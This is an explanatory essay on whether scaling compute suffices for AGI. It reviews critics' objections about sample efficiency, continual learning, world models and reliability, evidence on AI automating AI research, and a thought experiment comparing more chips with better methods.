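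The progress of the past six years also didn't come from compute alone. When larger pretraining runs did little for multi-step reasoning, labs added a new training stage that rewarded it. So those years are good evidence that labs with plenty of compute overcome obstacles, but weaker evidence that compute is the reason.

Critics name at least four abilities that today's models lack. Being confident that scaling will supply each one doesn't justify being equally confident that it will lead to AGI, which would require all of them. Someone who is 80% sure about each of four abilities should be only 41% sure about all four (0.8^4), if the four are independent. They probably aren't, because a model that learned from fewer examples would also learn faster on the job, and that raises the figure.

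### Learning from few examples

Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist and now head of Safe Superintelligence, told Patel in November 2025 that 2020 to 2025 had been an age of scaling and that the field was returning to an age of research, this time with big computers. His reason was that models generalise dramatically worse than people. He compared a model to a student who wins programming contests after 10,000 hours of practice, and said that a student who does nearly as well after 100 hours would probably have the better career.

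Sutskever clarified a few days later that scaling would keep bringing improvements but that something important would still be missing. The gains of 2026 therefore don't refute him, though this raises the question of what evidence would. He estimated that a system that learns as well as a person was 5 to 20 years away, so it is too early to judge that forecast.

Amodei concedes that models need far more text than people do, but guesses that this doesn't matter. He thinks pretraining partly replaces both evolution and childhood learning, so it is fairer to compare a person learning something new with a trained model learning from material in its prompt.

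In 2019, François Chollet defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, and he created the ARC-AGI puzzles, which need almost no prior knowledge, to measure it. He argued in 2024 that larger language models alone wouldn't solve them. GPT-3 scored 0% on the first version in 2020, and GPT-4o scored about 5% in 2024. OpenAI's o3, which was trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length, scored 76% in December 2024. By November 2026 the best score was 98.5%, according to Globaia, a group that publishes charts of AI progress.

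Chollet was right that bigger pretraining runs would barely raise scores on ARC-AGI, but the puzzles were not a lasting barrier to language models. On ARC-AGI-3, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median successful person on nearly every level when it could keep its earlier reasoning. So in small worlds with fixed rules, the best models now learn about as quickly as people within a single session, though they need vastly more text than a person to get to that point.

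### Learning after deployment

Patel's own objection is that models don't get better at a job by doing it. His video editors spend months learning his audience's tastes and his own. A model might do a seven-out-of-ten job of picking clips from a transcript, but he can't coach it to a nine as he would an employee. He doubts that AI will change the economy much until that is possible.

Amodei answered that a model can read what a new employee would have to learn. A programmer may take six months to understand a codebase, while a model reads all of it in its prompt. Patel replied that programming is a special case, because the codebase is a written record of the job and most jobs have nothing like it. That seems right for now, since nobody has written down much of what a good editor knows.

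If somebody did write it all down, the cluster could hold it. A person who hears and reads 30,000 words a day takes in about 3.75 million words, or around 5 million tokens, over six months of working days. At the memory use Epoch AI gives for Kimi K2.6, the stored results for that history would take up about 156 gigabytes. One GB200 rack has room for the model and about 80 such histories.

Storage is therefore not a major obstacle, which supports Amodei's description of long contexts as an engineering problem. Patel doubted how well models perform with long contexts. People report that models use very long inputs less well, and Amodei suggested that labs may be running models on longer texts than they trained them on.

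The alternative is to keep adjusting the parameters after release, as Legg suggested. Amodei saw a good chance that labs would solve this by early 2027 or 2028. As far as the companies have disclosed, the leading products of late 2026 still rely mainly on long histories, notes and summaries, so the critics' description still fits. But the claim that AI can't be very useful without this ability has weakened, because AI researchers already hand over a large part of their work to models that don't have it.

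### Acting on real experience

Richard Sutton, whose essay "The Bitter Lesson" is often cited in favour of scaling language models, thinks these models go against its argument. In a 2025 interview with Patel, he argued that they learn to predict what a person would say, not what would happen. In his account, they have no goal in the world, so nothing that happens after they respond can show them that they were wrong. He sees language models as another case of researchers building in human knowledge, and thinks systems that learn from their own experience will eventually overtake them.

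Patel suggested to Amodei that a system with the true core of human learning wouldn't need billions of dollars' worth of data and custom-built environments to learn Excel. Amodei replied that the environments, like a broad sample of web text, are there to give the model enough variety to generalise, not to teach it each skill separately.

RL has since moved the labs considerably closer to Sutton's position. A model that writes a program and gets a reward only if the tests pass is learning from results rather than from what a person would have said. But it does so before release, in settings that engineers built, and then largely stops. Sutton's forecast that imitation is a bad place to start proved correct in Go, where DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, which never saw a human game, beat the version that had started from human games by 100 to 0. The forecast remains untested for general office work,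 because nobody has built a system that learns such work from scratch. With no text to start from, that system might need far more experience than anyone could supply.

Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, has a related objection. He thinks an AI system needs an internal model of how the world behaves, and that predicting text won't produce one. He left Meta at the end of 2025 and founded a company to build such "world models". The Decoder's *OpenAI's chief scientist says AI progress has been surprisingly slow* reports that a growing number of researchers also regard language models as a dead end.

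LeCun's most specific prediction failed quickly. In January 2022 he said that even a "GPT-5000" would never learn from text that an object resting on a table moves when you push the table. ChatGPT and its successors easily answered questions like that. He also argued that small errors must accumulate over a long answer until it becomes wrong, but reasoning models often catch their own errors.

His broader point has held up better for physical work. In April, Brockman described robotics as still somewhat in the research phase. Internet data helps little with it because very little of that data records what a hand feels when, for example, it picks up an egg. Whether this counts against AGI depends on the definition, since several common ones cover only cognitive tasks.

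### Reliability

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has argued for decades that neural networks learn statistical patterns without firm rules, so they make absurd mistakes that more data won't fix. He proposes combining neural networks with the explicit symbols and logic of older AI. In 2022 he offered Musk a bet on five things AI would not be able to do by 2029: follow a film, answer questions about a novel, cook in an unfamiliar kitchen, write 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description, and convert published mathematical proofs into a form a computer can check. He said he would concede if AI managed three.

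With three years left in the bet, the last task, converting proofs into a form a computer can check, looks close to done. GPT-6 Astra took 17 hours to do this for the Navier–Stokes proof, although the bet specified arbitrary proofs. No robot can cook in an arbitrary kitchen. Whether the coding task has been met depends on how strictly one reads "bug-free", and Marcus also required that it be done "reliably".

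*AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports OpenAI's figures for its own research work in November 2026. Working without help, agents completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours, but they failed 75% of complex coding tasks in inference. An engineer with that failure rate in one part of the job would not keep it, even if the rest of their work were excellent.

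METR's measurements show that requiring higher reliability greatly shortens the tasks a model can handle. In February 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% success rate on tasks that take a person about 12 hours, but an 80% success rate only on tasks of about 70 minutes. Many jobs need 99% reliability, and on METR's curve those two points imply that the model would reach it only on tasks of about 19 seconds. Extending the curve that far is crude, since a few broken test questions would be enough to produce the same result.

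Optimists can answer this objection with the same curve. Going from 19 seconds to an eight-hour day takes between ten and eleven doublings. If the curve keeps its shape and moves outward at the recent pace of one doubling every 129 days, a model would do a full day's work with 99% reliability in late 2029, with no special method for reliability. Of the four objections, this one has described the models most accurately, but it is also the one that a continuation of the trend would be enough to overcome.

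### One or two more ideas

Demis Hassabis takes a position between the two camps. He thinks labs should scale current systems as far as they can, because these will be at least a key part of AGI, but that one or two more breakthroughs comparable to the Transformer may be needed. The gaps he tends to name include continual learning, memory and long-term planning. In late 2025 he described Google DeepMind's effort as roughly half scaling and half new ideas. According to Kanchwala's October 2026 article, Hassabis now expects AGI within two to three years.

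This view fits the history since 2020 better than either extreme. Large pretraining runs produced models good enough for RL to work on, and RL then added reasoning that pretraining alone had not produced. But "one or two" is hard to test, because anyone can decide afterwards which changes counted as breakthroughs. Amodei, for example, describes reasoning models roughly as more of the same blob with a second objective function.

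People who doubt that compute alone is enough can also expect AGI soon. Legg thinks AI will need more than scale to learn over months. Still, on 25 November 2026 he put the chance of minimal AGI before 2028 at over 50%, with a provisional estimate of 65%. He evidently expects researchers to soon find what else is needed.

### Letting the cluster do the research

Compute might also be enough indirectly, because a cluster that can run thousands of AI researchers could use them to look for whatever current methods lack. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, argues that "given enough compute" the trend points towards AI that designs its own successor, but says AI can't do this yet.

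Anthropic has since tried to measure how far it has automated its AI R&D. It divided the work of making its models into 378 kinds of task and had Claude rate how much of each one AI did. Campbell (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, reported the result for August 2026. "Leads" means that Claude took a broad request and did most of the task, and a person approved the result. According to Globaia, the monthly shares from March to August were 1, 3, 12, 14, 22 and 26%. No part of the work was fully automated.

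Anthropic used its own model to rate that model's contribution, which is a reason to doubt the ratings. The model's ratings exactly matched those of staff 59% of the time, while two staff members rating the same task matched only 35% of the time. The model therefore agreed with staff at least as often as staff agreed with each other, although both might overrate the tools.

OpenAI's data come from bills, which are harder to exaggerate. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that by mid-August the median researcher was using over $600 of agent computing a day at public prices, and the top tenth of users over $7,000. Agents worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every human working day. Emberson fitted the growth rate in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*. Doubling every month for a year would multiply spending by 4,096, so this growth can't continue for long. Willison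 guesses that the steep rise in late July began when staff got access to the model that became GPT-6 Astra.

Spending measures effort, though, and a researcher can spend $600 on attempts that fail. More than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks at OpenAI needed at least one human intervention, and people still chose what to work on. High-level planning made up a tiny share of what the agents wrote. Planning shows signs of progress too. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes a test at difficult points in real research sessions, where Claude's choice of next step matched the human researcher's judgment 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% by April.

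### From more code to faster progress

METR (2026) worked out how much more productive a researcher becomes when AI multiplies the amount of code. Anthropic's contributors were producing 8 times as much. METR's formulas are

U = [β × g^(σ−1) + (1 − β)]^(1/(σ−1)) and M = g^σ / U^(σ−1)

U is the gain in the researcher's productivity and M is the increase in code, here 8. β is the share of time spent coding before AI, g is how many times more productive an hour of coding has become, and σ measures how easily extra code can substitute for other work.

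Suppose coding used to take 30% of a researcher's time. If code substitutes easily for other work (σ = 2), g is 3.9 and U is 1.9. If it substitutes poorly (σ = 0.5), g is 36 but U is 1.8. If coding used to take half of the time, U is between 2.7 and 2.9. Eight times the code therefore makes a researcher two or three times as productive, if the extra code is as useful as the old.

How much this speeds up AI progress is disputed. Anthropic has estimated that doubling the pace would take a productivity gain of around 40-fold, about ten times what it observed. Redwood Research, in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, considers that far too pessimistic and guesses that speeding up the researchers' work fivefold would be enough. Benjamin Todd judged in the spring, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, that researchers had become noticeably more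 productive, but probably not enough for a large acceleration.

Estimates of the overall effect rose through 2026. In February, Amodei put the speedup from coding models at 15–20%, up from perhaps 5% six months earlier. In August, Anthropic described its research as significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). METR examined Anthropic from the inside between August and October and, according to Globaia's summary, concluded that the company was improving its models at about twice its earlier pace, though 1.3 or 3 times was also possible. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the speedup and ruled out faster growth in training compute as a cause.

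If that is right, Anthropic's 40-fold requirement was much too high. But the finding is based on one company, tasks with clear specifications, and evidence that Anthropic mostly redacted from the published version. When METR added other labs' models to the trend, the speedup fell to 1.4 times. METR also found that AI couldn't yet make major contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training.

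The AI Futures Project put METR's result into its forecasting model, and all six of its forecasters now expect that in 2027 an AI will match the best human researchers at choosing experiments and do all of the coding. The newsletter Scheme replied that a single jump in pace fits the data as well as a self-reinforcing loop does. If the jump came from one larger training run, Scheme would expect superintelligence around 2030.

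### Experiments need the same chips

AI systems doing research would have to test their ideas on the same chips they run on. If half of a project's time is spent waiting for experiments to finish, doing everything else instantly would only double the project's speed.

The 600-exaFLOP/s cluster could run more AI researchers than it could supply with large experiments. Running 10,000 agents on a model the size of Kimi K2.6 would take about 2% of its capacity. The compute for a 100-day run on the cluster would be enough for about 5,500 experiments the size of GPT-3's training, or one per agent about every six months.

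OpenAI acknowledges that compute limits progress and may do so more as other bottlenecks disappear. In August, it restricted work on Astra for security reasons, and the number of chips assigned to models of that class fell by 59% in a week. Researchers moved other projects onto the chips and made up about 85% of the drop, which suggests they had plenty of experiments waiting.

The reply is that labs waste a lot of their experiments. Better researchers would choose more informative ones, catch bugs before a run starts and learn more from small models. They could also write faster software, which has the same effect as buying chips. METR looked for bottlenecks in algorithms, compute and data and saw no clear one for the next 12 months, though it changed its mind several times during the work. The reply is weakest for methods that help only in large models, because even better researchers would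 need large experiments to test them. If those methods have produced most of the past gains, as Gundlach and colleagues found, thousands of AI researchers on a fixed cluster would speed up progress for a while and then have to wait for compute.

### Two teams

Two hypothetical teams each have 100 days. The chip team has the 600-exaFLOP/s cluster but can use only methods from 2020, while the methods team knows everything labs know today but has only 2020 hardware.

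The chip team has to train in 16 bits, because 8-bit training is a newer method. This limits its cluster to a peak of 300 exaFLOP/s, and at a third of peak speed the team gets 8.6 × 10^26 FLOP. The methods team uses the machine with 10,000 GPUs that Microsoft announced for OpenAI in 2020. If they were all V100s, Nvidia's leading chip until that year, their combined 16-bit peak was 1.25 exaFLOP/s. At a third of peak speed, this team gets 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP, about 240 times less than the chip team.

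Which run comes out ahead depends on how fast methods have improved. The next table shows the compute a 2020 team would have needed to match each run, assuming six years of improvement at three of the published rates.

| Yearly gain from methods | Chip team | Methods team | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.57× | 8.6 × 10^26 | 5.4 × 10^25 | Chip team, 16-fold |
| 3× | 8.6 × 10^26 | 2.6 × 10^27 | Methods team, 3-fold |
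| 10× | 8.6 × 10^26 | 3.6 × 10^30 | Methods team, 4,200-fold |

The chip team would follow Kaplan's scaling law, the best guide available in 2020, and train a model with roughly 100 trillion parameters on about 1.5 trillion tokens, which is far too little text for a model that size. The corrected Chinchilla formula gives it a removable loss of 0.080, hardly better than the 0.084 of a well-balanced model trained with 1/43 of the compute. The chip team's model would contain an enormous amount of knowledge and continue almost any text convincingly. Without RL on reasoning, it would probably be poor at working through a long problem. GPT-3's design could also process only 2,048 tokens at a time.

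Predicting what the methods team could build is less speculative, because a similar model already exists. Training DeepSeek-V3 took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, which fits the team's budget and leaves enough for the RL that turned it into an early reasoning model. The methods of late 2026 should do better, but many of them depend on training data written by larger models, which this team could never have trained. The team's machine would need about 130 years to match the 100-day run on the 600-exaFLOP/s cluster.

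Neither team gets to AGI by any of the usual definitions, but the chip team could more easily make up for what it lacks. If it were allowed to do research, it could repeat the largest of the fixed-budget experiments behind the Chinchilla law in about 30 seconds, and would soon discover that its model needed more text. It could then try thousands of other ideas, including RL. The methods team could make its software faster, but it couldn't turn 10,000 old GPUs into 120,000 new ones, whatever it learned about training. More compute can therefore lead to better methods, provided somebody, human or AI, uses it to look for them.
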